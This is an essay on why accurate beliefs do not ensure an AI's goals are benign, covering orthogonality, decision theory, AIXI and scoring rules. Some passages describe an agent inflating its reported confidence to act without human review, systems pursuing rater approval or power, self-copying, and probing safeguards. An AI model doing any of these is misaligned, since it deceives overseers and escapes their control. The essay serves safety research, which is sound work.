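# Why an accurate world model does not guarantee benign goals

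## The argument that a well-informed AI would be a safe one

In its simplest form, a recurring argument about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system will not do great harm if it represents the world accurately and is less confident where it lacks knowledge. The argument is appealing because ignorance and overconfidence cause much of the damage people do. AI companies also want accurate systems anyway, so if the argument were correct, they would get safety with little extra work. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have each proposed a route to safe AI that relies on the pursuit of truth, though the two routes have little else in common.

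The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). If the thesis is correct, a system could be right about nearly everything and still try to bring about something terrible.

Words like "smart", "rational" and "truthful" make the disagreement unclear because each can refer to what a system predicts, what it is trying to do, or what it tells people.

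### Beliefs, goals and statements

A hospital computer system might, for example, recommend doses of a blood thinner. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, too much causes bleeding, and the right amount varies widely between patients.

The system's world model is whatever it uses to predict what is the case and what would follow from an action. Here that might be a handful of equations that turn age, weight and diet into a predicted clotting time, or it might be a neural network with millions of numerical weights and no equation that anyone could read off. (Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reserve it for the component that generates theories to explain data, and give the job of answering questions to a separate "inference machine". In the broader sense both parts belong to the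 world model.)

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. Suppose the system makes ten forecasts, each giving a patient a 70% chance of being in the safe range after a week. If seven come true, the forecasts were calibrated, and if only four do, the system was overconfident. In practice, evaluators pool many more than ten forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated system would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. For its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI sorted the model's answers to expert-level questions into ten bands by stated confidence, compared average confidence with the share of correct answers in each band, and combined the gaps into a single error figure.

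A system can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 70% of patients on a ward do well, a system that gives every patient a 70% chance of doing well is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between patients at all. The argument for well-informed AI therefore requires a system that can discriminate between cases as well as being calibrated.

Bayes' rule describes how such a system should learn. Say that one patient in ten is unusually sensitive to the drug. That 10% is the prior, the probability before any evidence about this particular patient comes in. A blood test on the first day then reads high, which happens with 80% of sensitive patients and 20% of the others. Out of 100 patients, 8 of the 10 sensitive ones will read high, and so will 18 of the other 90. The chance that a patient with a high reading is sensitive is therefore 8 in 26:

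$$\frac{0.10\times 0.80}{0.10\times 0.80+0.90\times 0.20}\approx 0.31$$

This 31% is the posterior, and it can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists a bad prior and insufficient data among the possible causes.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent is trying to bring about. For the dosing system, it might rank a stable patient highest, a minor bleed lower, and a fatal bleed lowest. Engineers can rarely write out a utility function in full. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) calls explicit utility functions impossible for all but the very simplest goals. In most real systems, the term therefore describes what the system's choices tend towards, and there is no table of numbers to inspect.

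Final goals differ from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Petersen illustrates the difference with an imaginary machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine mines ore only to make paperclips, and it would stop mining if it found a better source of metal. In the hospital, ordering a second blood test is an instrumental goal, and the patient's health is presumably the final one. A goal is benign if pursuing it competently does not seriously harm people.

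An accurate system can still be dishonest with its users. A system is accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it. As a practical stand-in for belief, it uses the answer a model gives when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with the model's replies to related questions. By these definitions, a dosing system that rates a dose as dangerous but reports it as safe is dishonest, even if its rating is accurate. A system that faithfully reports an incorrect estimate from a faulty model is honest but inaccurate.

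Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a somewhat wider sense. For them, an honest system is calibrated, and its answers do not depend on the effects those answers will have. Such a system can still make mistakes.

### Mistake, aim and misuse

An AI system can do harm because it has a false belief, because of what it is trying to do, or because of what a person uses it to do. This division follows *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks by who, if anyone, knows about or intends the harm. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In misuse, the user intends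 the harm. They add a fourth category for harms that arise from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, groups AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The summary's example of a malfunction is misleading information. But a system can mislead because its world model is wrong, or because its output differs from an accurate world model. Better knowledge fixes only the first problem, so the two need separate categories when assessing whether a well-informed AI would be safe.

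Nobody in the debate disputes that accuracy reduces accidental harm, and the dosing system shows by how much. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sensitive to the drug. A system that can't identify them keeps everyone on the standard dose and overdoses all 100. A system that halves the dose after a high reading, until a second test shows whether the patient is sensitive, spares 80 of them but also retests 180 patients who were never at risk. With a better test that flags 95% of sensitive patients, the system overdoses only five.

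The hospital's managers might instead tune the system to shorten stays. The quickest way to get patients discharged is to dose high, so that the blood reaches its target level in days and any bleeding happens at home. The system may predict those bleeds accurately, in which case it has no false belief for better data to correct. If the managers wanted short stays without the bleeding, the system is misaligned, because its goal differs from the one they meant to give it. If they did not care about the bleeding, the system is doing what they intended, so it is not misaligned under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, though the patients are no better off. The term "harm by aim" covers both cases.

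Misuse can occur even when a system is just as its makers wanted it. If a poisoner asks which dose would kill without drawing attention, a correct answer causes harm by helping the poisoner.

The boundaries between the categories are not perfectly sharp. Shah and colleagues count a system as "knowingly" causing harm even if its training has led it to believe sincerely that the harmful action is good. One could call that belief a mistake about ethics, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether better reasoning would correct it. A case can also fit more than one category, as it would if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

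Still, the division matters because each kind of harm calls for different remedies. Shah and colleagues list "improving AI capabilities" first among their four remedies for mistakes. For misuse, they propose tighter security, restricted access and training models to refuse. For misalignment, they propose better human oversight of training, and monitoring in case the training fails. They also expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already deals well with mistakes. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers only harm large enough to significantly hurt humanity. If they are right, the harm that accuracy most clearly prevents is the smallest part of the catastrophic risk.

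Aligning an AI with human goals does not prevent misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a highly capable aligned AI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk.

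### Who makes the argument, and how

Everyone accepts that accuracy prevents mistakes, so the versions worth examining are those that promise something about a system's aims or its conduct.

Some philosophers think that a good enough reasoner would discover what is good. Petersen argues that nobody can write a complex final goal into a machine in advance, so the machine would have to learn its goals. Learning them amounts to reasoning about them, and ethics can enter into that reasoning. Häggström reports in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that Müller and Cannon think a generally intelligent AI would work out that killing all humans is wrong, and would refrain. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, sees "a decent chance, and not certainty" that humans and AI would agree on moral values, provided that moral truths are real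 in the way mathematical truths are. Hendrycks (2023), who does not endorse the view, lists three separate premises that it needs in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, including that the true moral claims are good for humans when AIs apply them.

Musk's version of the argument relies on curiosity rather than moral truth. In July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He still put truth and curiosity first in an interview that aired in October 2026, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

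Others argue that uncertainty makes a system safer, because a system that tracks how unsure it is will hold back where a confident one would act mistakenly. A 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues builds an explicit notion of uncertainty into every component to counter overconfident predictions. They would also use the system as a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

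The same group makes the more radical suggestion of building a system with no goals at all. Such a system, called a predictor, would output probabilities without choosing them for their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that their design, Scientist AI, could forecast the behaviour of schemers and liars without scheming or lying itself, much as a criminologist can study fraud without committing it.

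A final view is that more accurate models misbehave less in practice, whatever the reason. Companies tend to imply this in how they report their tests rather than state it outright. xAI, for example, lists calibration error among its measures of "loss of control" risk, alongside a separate test for lying. Ren and colleagues criticize this way of thinking and call it "safetywashing" when gains in capability are presented as gains in safety. They complain that developers often mistake tests of factual accuracy for tests of honesty.

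### A guarantee and a tendency

These versions differ in strength as well as in content. If an accurate world model guaranteed benign goals, no accurate system could have a harmful aim. One example would refute the guarantee, even if nobody had built it yet, so long as somebody could. Thought experiments and small laboratory models are therefore good evidence against a guarantee, though they are weak evidence about what AI systems are usually like.

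The weaker claim is that accuracy makes benign goals more likely. A pharmacologist who poisons a colleague disproves the idea that knowing about drugs guarantees using them kindly, but one case can't show whether pharmacologists are, on the whole, more or less dangerous than other people. That would require comparing how often each group does harm. Testing for a tendency in AI likewise requires many systems, separate measurements of accuracy and harmful conduct, and some accounting for other differences between the systems. Those differences are hard to account for because the companies that can afford to train the most accurate models may also spend the most on training them to behave. Accuracy and good conduct would then rise together even if neither influenced the other.

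Several of the argument's defenders claim only that a well-informed AI would tend to be safe. Petersen concludes that an ethical superintelligence is "more probable" than its best-known doubters allow. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk in February 2026 why Grok, xAI's model, would come to care about human consciousness, Musk answered, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." One accurate but malevolent AI would not prove either man wrong. How reassuring the tendency is depends on its size and on the stakes. If accuracy cut the chance of a harmful aim from 2% to 1%, that would be well worth having in a dosing assistant, but it would be little protection in a system powerful enough that a single failure could not be undone.

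A 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. Under the stated assumptions, that probability is low. They exclude honest mistakes and human misuse, so the theorem covers only harm that arises from the predictor's own hidden aims. A single dangerous predictor would not contradict the bound, so a critic has to challenge the assumptions.

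## Why Bayesian reasoning leaves an agent's goals open

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise its probabilities when evidence comes in. To choose an act, the reasoner also needs a utility function. Decision theorists combine the two by taking each outcome $o$ that an act $a$ might have, multiplying its probability by its utility, and adding up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

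The total is the act's expected utility, and a rational agent, on the orthodox view, picks the act for which it is highest.

Two agents can share every belief and still choose opposite actions because their goals differ. Suppose each must decide whether to shut a valve on a town's water main. Both believe that shutting it would cut off the town's water with probability 0.9, and that leaving it open carries a 0.05 chance of an outage. The first agent assigns an outage a utility of −100, the second assigns it +100, and both assign 0 to an uninterrupted supply. For the first agent, shutting the valve has an expected utility of −90 and leaving it open has −5, so it leaves the valve open. For the second, the figures are +90 and +5, so it shuts the valve.

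More evidence doesn't resolve the agents' disagreement. If both learn that a backup main would keep most of the town supplied, the chance of an outage after shutting the valve might fall to 0.3. The first agent then compares −30 for shutting the valve with −5 for leaving it open, the second compares +30 with +5, and neither changes its mind. If they learn instead that the pipe is about to burst, so that an outage has probability 0.6 with the valve open and 0.1 with it shut, both change their minds but still disagree. Evidence could end the conflict only by showing that an outage is equally likely either way, and then neither agent would care whether the valve was open or shut.

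This follows from the form of Bayes' rule. When evidence $e$ arrives, the new probability of an outcome is

$$P(o\mid a,e)=\frac{P(e\mid o,a)\,P(o\mid a)}{P(e\mid a)}$$

and $U$ appears nowhere in it.

Evidence can change what an agent wants as a means to something else. An agent might assign a utility of +100 to a water outage because it thinks the water is poisoned, and a clean laboratory result would then lead it to oppose shutting the valve. Its final goal, keeping people from being poisoned, was benign all along, but the outcome "outage" was too coarse a description of what it cared about. Accurate beliefs resolve many disagreements of this kind, which only look like conflicts of value, but they would not change the preference of an agent that wants the outage for its own sake.

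The two agents have different preferences, not the same preference on different scales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a utility function of this kind is unique up to positive linear transformation, so one can move the zero point or change the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, without changing the agent's choices. Turning −100 into +100 takes multiplication by a negative number, which reverses every preference. The same entry describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, trace the point to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them, and they conclude that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. Anyone who thinks a sufficiently rational agent would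 reject the second agent's goal needs a premise from moral philosophy, because neither Bayes' rule nor the expected utility formula supplies one.

### An ideal reasoner with any goal

The valve example has only two agents, so we can check whether the gap between belief and goal closes in a much more general reasoner. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is about as general as a reasoner can be. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes how AIXI works in cycles, in which it acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It begins without knowing what sort of world it is in, so its hypotheses are all the worlds that a computer program could simulate, including all the rules by which such a program could hand out rewards. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each additional bit of length halves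 it. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI's method of prediction has the lowest cumulative error of any method, averaged over all computable environments, and that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the same starting weights.

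Hutter made the reward part of the input because humans will eventually be the agent's environment and "want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". His theory is parameter-free, as he says, in the sense that nobody has to tune it, but whoever controls the reward signal decides what earns reward. AIXI would learn to keep the reservoirs full or to cause outages, depending on which was rewarded. In either case, its goal would be the reward itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that pursuing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever form of reward they chose.

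Wyeth and Hutter then remove the reward signal. They keep AIXI's beliefs but let the agent maximise any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events in the very distant future make very little difference. This condition excludes some odd goals, such as pressing a button exactly once but as late as possible, for which no policy is optimal because a later date would always be better. Cruel goals can still satisfy it. So can curiosity, since an earlier design by Laurent Orseau, an agent that seeks surprise, is a special case of this framework, but somebody still has to choose curiosity as the agent's utility function.

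This theoretical result shows that an ideal Bayesian learner can have a harmful goal, so Bayesian reasoning alone cannot guarantee benign goals. It is much weaker evidence about machines that anyone could build, because AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculations exactly, however long it runs. Hutter's cut-down version, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$, still needs computation of the order of $t\cdot 2^{l}$ per cycle. For programs of up to 100 bits, $2^{l}$ is about $10^{30}$.

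AIXI's hypotheses also leave out AIXI itself, because they cover only computable worlds and AIXI is not computable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is running him. A real machine, however, is part of the world it acts on, and someone can unplug it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any world containing a second AIXI.

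One could therefore object that AIXI is not an accurate reasoner, because it is wrong about itself. The best-known repair gives the agent and the worlds it considers access to the same hypothetical device, a "reflective oracle", so that the agent can appear in its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. The repair changes what the agent can believe, but the agent still maximises reward, so the repair gives no reason to expect a better goal.

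### What a forecasting score rewards

AI developers often train and test a system's probabilities with a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a forecast according to what then happens. A scoring rule is proper if, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines it, a forecaster expects the smallest penalty when the forecast matches its actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $r$ and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster whose real belief is $p$, the expected penalty is

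$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, and makes it zero by reporting $r=p$. If it believes an outage has probability 0.9 and reports 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.09. Reporting 0.6 doubles this to 0.18.

Such scores reward forecasts for distinguishing between cases as well as for being calibrated. Bröcker (2008) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits into three parts: how uncertain the events are in themselves, how far the forecasts are from calibrated, and how well they separate one case from another. On the ward where 70% of patients do well, a system that gives everyone 70% gets an average Brier penalty of 0.21. A system that correctly gives half the patients 95% and the other half 45% is no better calibrated, but its average penalty is about 0.15.

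A proper score therefore rewards knowledge in a fairly full sense, but it doesn't measure what the forecaster wants or what anyone does with the forecast. The two valve agents would give identical forecasts about the town's water and earn identical scores, so a developer who selected agents by Brier score could not tell them apart.

The guarantee of honest reporting also depends on the forecaster having no other stake in its report. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must state its confidence before acting. The agent gains from acting without human review, and is automatically allowed to do so if its stated confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the agent's true confidence is 0.7. Reporting 0.8 adds only $(0.1)^2=0.01$ to its expected Brier penalty, so it will exaggerate whenever acting without review is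 worth more than 0.01 to it. Lovén and colleagues prove that any reward for autonomy that varies with the report breaks strict properness, and in 540 experimental configurations they found the inflation that their theory predicts. Good calibration in tests where a system has no other stake in its report is therefore weak evidence about what it will report when it does have one.

When a system picks its own answers, the choice between two proper scoring rules can affect which answers it gives. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines language models that earn one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty that grows with the gap between their stated confidence and the result. With the Brier penalty, a model that accurately reports its probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p^2$, so choosing a likelier answer always increases it. With a logarithmic penalty, choosing a likelier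 answer can reduce the expected reward. Using natural logarithms, an answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns exactly 0. Both penalties reward accurate confidence reports, but the logarithmic one can train a model to give an answer that is certain to be wrong instead of a reasonable guess.

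### Whether belief and value come apart

So far we have treated probabilities and utilities as separate things inside an agent. A decision theorist might object that we can observe only an agent's choices, and that beliefs and utilities are our way of making sense of those choices.

The objection draws on representation theorems, which derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms (one is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero point and unit. According to *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Savage first extracts the probabilities from the preferences, then uses them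 to define the utilities. To get this uniqueness, he assumes that the agent can rank even acts that have the same consequence however the world turns out, such as one that keeps the taps running whether or not the pipes have burst. Later work weakened this assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credit Gaifman and Liu with a proof that needs only two such acts.

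A rival theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, with a central proof by Ethan Bolker, avoids those peculiar acts by ranking propositions such as "the water goes off". But Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences then no longer determine a single probability function. One agent might give an outage a probability of one half, and value it at −1 and an uninterrupted supply at +1. Another might give an outage a probability of one quarter, and value it at −2 and an uninterrupted supply at +⅔. For both agents, probability times value is −½ for the outage and +½ for the supply. If their finer-grained beliefs and values differ by the same rescaling, the two agents have the same preferences throughout, so on this theory no choice would distinguish them.

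Extra conditions restore uniqueness, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions unbounded utility as one of them. The rescaling multiplies each proposition's probability by a factor that depends on how good or bad the proposition is. If utility had no upper or lower bound, some of the rescaled probabilities would be negative, which rules the rescaling out.

The objection is right that an agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal how much of its caution comes from thinking an accident likely and how much from strongly wanting to avoid one. Behaviour therefore can't always confirm that two agents have the same beliefs but different goals. But the objection doesn't show that the valve agents share a goal. One prefers the outage and the other prefers the supply, and the permitted rescalings never reverse a preference. Both agents satisfy Savage's axioms, and under his theorem they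 have the same probabilities and opposite utilities.

Some philosophers also doubt that the theorems reveal what beliefs and desires are. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the expected utility framework. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems cannot define degrees of belief and utilities. If they are right, an agent's beliefs are more than a summary of its choices, and the objection is much weaker. With an AI system, we may at least be able to examine the internal machinery, and an engineer who builds a forecasting module and a separate planner has separated beliefs from desires by design.

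A stronger objection to separability is that learning can force a change in an agent's utility function. An agent defines its goal in the terms of its world model, and a better model may have different terms. Suppose that the second valve agent began with a crude model in which "outage" meant a low reading on a pressure gauge. It then learns about leaks, storage tanks and bottled water. Low readings, dry taps and thirsty people used to coincide in its model, but now they don't, so its utility function has to specify which of them it wants. Bayes' rule doesn't determine that choice. The agent might settle on low readings and harmlessly tamper with the gauge, but nothing in the improved model favours that interpretation because it is harmless.

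A similar gap appears in AIXI. Some of its hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time. Wyeth and Hutter explain that this can represent either a chance that the agent dies or ignorance about what comes next, and that anyone who gives AIXI a new utility function has to choose between these interpretations. In one of their examples, a risky action gives a reward of 2 each time and a safe one gives 1, later rewards count for less, and the risky action has a 50% chance of ending the sequence. If the end counts as death with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth ⅔ and always playing safe is worth 1. If the agent ignores the possibility of an ending and rescales its other probabilities to sum to 1, always taking the risk is worth 2. The same data can thus support opposite policies, depending on which interpretation is chosen.

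A world model also limits an agent's goals, because the agent can't pursue what it can't represent. A thermostat has no concept of a town, so it can't protect or harm one on purpose. This is one reason the orthogonality thesis includes the qualifier "more or less." As its world model grows, an agent becomes able to pursue new goals, both benevolent and malevolent.

### Knowing what people want

An advanced system's world model would include people and what they care about, but understanding human values perfectly would not by itself make the system share them. In the expected utility formula, facts about what people want enter through $P$, like any other facts. If the second valve agent learns exactly how much the residents would hate an outage, it can predict who will complain, who will come to reopen the valve, and how soon. It then uses those predictions to pursue the goal it already had.

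Learning a person's preferences from behaviour is also harder than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They model the person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair fits if $p(R)$ equals the observed behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that makes the pair fit.

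A resident who fills a kettle every morning may want tea and be good at getting it. She may instead want to avoid tea but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve her. Or she may want nothing and fill the kettle anyway. All three explanations predict the same behavior, so watching her for longer won't show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account does not identify what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair $(p,R)$. Flipping the sign of both parts of any pair yields a person who wants the opposite and plans backwards. The flip takes only a few extra symbols of code, so the two accounts are about equally simple. Other absurd accounts, including the one on which the person wants nothing, are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also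 argue, though only as a conjecture, that a sensible account is a good deal more complicated, since it has to specify each human bias in detail, down to why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived one the right answer could be the shortest program.

In their view, a "normative assumption" breaks the tie. This is a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and the observer can't get it from observation alone. People read one another's wishes fairly well because they share such assumptions. The result shows that predicting human behaviour perfectly isn't enough to learn what we want. It doesn't rule out machines ever learning it, since an AI could presumably be given these assumptions too.

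Language models may already have picked up many of these assumptions, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain and criticise one another's conduct. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the models absorb human values together with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them. He also argues that an intelligence without values would be overwhelmed by possibilities, since it couldn't tell which of countless facts were relevant. This is a fair criticism of arguments from AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and can consider everything, whereas a practical system needs some sense of what matters. But the agent that wants the town's water off has to pay attention to the same pumps and pipes as the agent that wants it on, so an agent can judge what is relevant without being kind. Heylighen says that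 the real challenge is "ensuring LLMs intelligently apply learned ethical values", which implies that a model could learn them and fail to apply them.

A better argument for optimism is that a rich world model makes a good goal easier to specify. Designers can't tell a controller that knows only pressures and flow rates to avoid hurting the residents, because it has no concept of residents or of hurting them. They would have to write rules about pressure and hope that these covered every case. If a system already has a detailed concept of human welfare, designers need only direct it towards that concept, and the goal improves as the concept does. This is a real advantage because nobody can write out a full list of human values by hand. An ideal Bayesian agent is free to have an excellent goal as well as a terrible one, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a utility function which users can specify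 may be just what AI alignment needs.

A system does not adopt a goal just because its world model makes that goal possible to specify. Developers still have to find the right concept among the millions of numerical weights in a network, or train the system so that its choices depend on that concept and not on a similar one. A better world model also represents the similar concepts more precisely. A system with a detailed model of welfare will also have a detailed model of what its human raters approve of, and if its training rewards approval, its choices may come to track approval instead. Genewein and colleagues describe a route to general AI that begins with a very large predictor and adds planning and decision-making. On that route, the system could have knowledge of human values before it used that knowledge for anything, and its goal would depend on what the developers did next.

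## How better knowledge changes the harm a wrong goal can do

Accurate beliefs are as useful to an agent with a harmful goal as to one with a kind goal. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that any agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

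### Good's theorem

The proof compares two plans. The agent can choose an act now, or it can first run a costless test with possible results $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ and then choose. Before the test, the two plans have these expected utilities:

$$\text{choose now: }\ \max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)\qquad\quad \text{test first: }\ \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)$$

If the agent tests before acting, it can pick the best act for each result instead of one act for all of them. It could still ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so testing first can't lower its expected utility. Testing raises expected utility if there is any chance of a result that would make the original choice no longer the best.

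Both agents at the town's water main would therefore want to inspect the pipe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is about to burst. If the pipe is sound, shutting the valve causes an outage with probability 0.9 and leaving it open never does. If the pipe is about to burst, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. Without an inspection, the agent that dislikes outages leaves the valve open, and the town has a 12% chance of losing its water. A free inspection lets that agent shut the valve when the pipe is failing, which cuts the chance to 2%. The agent that likes outages shuts the valve if it can't inspect the pipe, for a 74% chance of an outage, and an inspection raises this to 84%. The inspection is worth 10 units of utility to each agent. (With only two acts available, agents with exactly opposite utilities always gain equally from the same evidence.)

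These gains are expected gains, and true evidence can still lead to a worse result. Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she would stay in. She then learns, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes out, but the day is windy and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had by staying in.

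The theorem also has exceptions. Evidence may take more resources to gather than it is worth, or learning it may spoil something the agent values. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who would rather not know who the villain is before choosing a crime novel. People may also respond to an agent's curiosity in ways that leave it worse off. For example, developers might tighten an AI agent's permissions whenever it probes its safeguards.

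An agent can also misread its evidence. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "teal or ochre" if it is ochre and "rose or teal" otherwise. A bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't is a bad one when the chance of teal is one in three. Either answer, taken at face value, raises that chance to a half and makes the bet look good. The theorem can also fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility in the standard way. These include some risk-averse agents and, as Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?*, some agents with imprecise probabilities.

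None of these exceptions depends on whether the agent's goal is benign. Good's theorem covers only the agent's own utility, so the effect on everyone else depends on how their interests relate to its goal. A hospital system tuned for short stays might learn that high doses get patients home sooner, or it might learn of a safer drug that also shortens stays. The theorem implies only that the system can expect to get better at shortening stays.

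### When accuracy raises expected harm

A simple model shows how much difference the goal makes. An agent with a harmful aim succeeds with probability $q$, which stands for its accuracy. Success does harm $H$ and a blunder does harm $h$, so the expected harm is

$$qH+(1-q)h$$

With $H=100$ and $h=10$, the expected harm from an agent with a wrong goal, $qH+(1-q)h$, rises from 19 at $q=0.1$ to 91 at $q=0.9$. A benign agent does no harm when it succeeds, so its expected harm is $(1-q)h$, which falls from 9 to 1 over the same range.

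The result for the harmful agent reverses when $h$ is greater than $H$. For example, an agent that wants to cut off one street for an hour might flood the whole district by mistake. With $H=10$ and $h=100$, its expected harm falls from 91 to 19 as it becomes more accurate.

Developers often don't know which kind of agent they have built. If the probability of a harmful aim is $m$, the expected harm is $mqH+(1-q)h$, and greater accuracy increases it whenever $m$ exceeds $h/H$. With the original figures, that threshold is 10%. If $m$ is 2%, greater accuracy cuts expected harm from 9.2 to 2.8, but if $m$ is 20%, it raises expected harm from 11 to 19. The threshold falls as the harm from success grows. If success would do 10,000 units of harm, the threshold is 0.1%, and with a 1% chance of a harmful aim, expected harm rises from 19 to 91, as it did in the original example.

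A more accurate world model might also lower $m$, the chance of a harmful aim. But if $q$, the chance of success, rises from 0.1 to 0.9, successful harm becomes rarer only if $m$ falls to less than a ninth of what it was. Cutting $m$ from 2% to 1% would not be enough.

### Goals that leave something out

Designers are more likely to give a system a proxy goal that omits something people value than to give it a harmful goal deliberately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when such a proxy does damage. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes and always prefer more of each. A robot's proxy covers only some of these attributes, and limited resources eventually force the robot to trade one attribute against another. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

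Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent limited attention and space on the screen, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If these begin at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the robot's progress might look like this:

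| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

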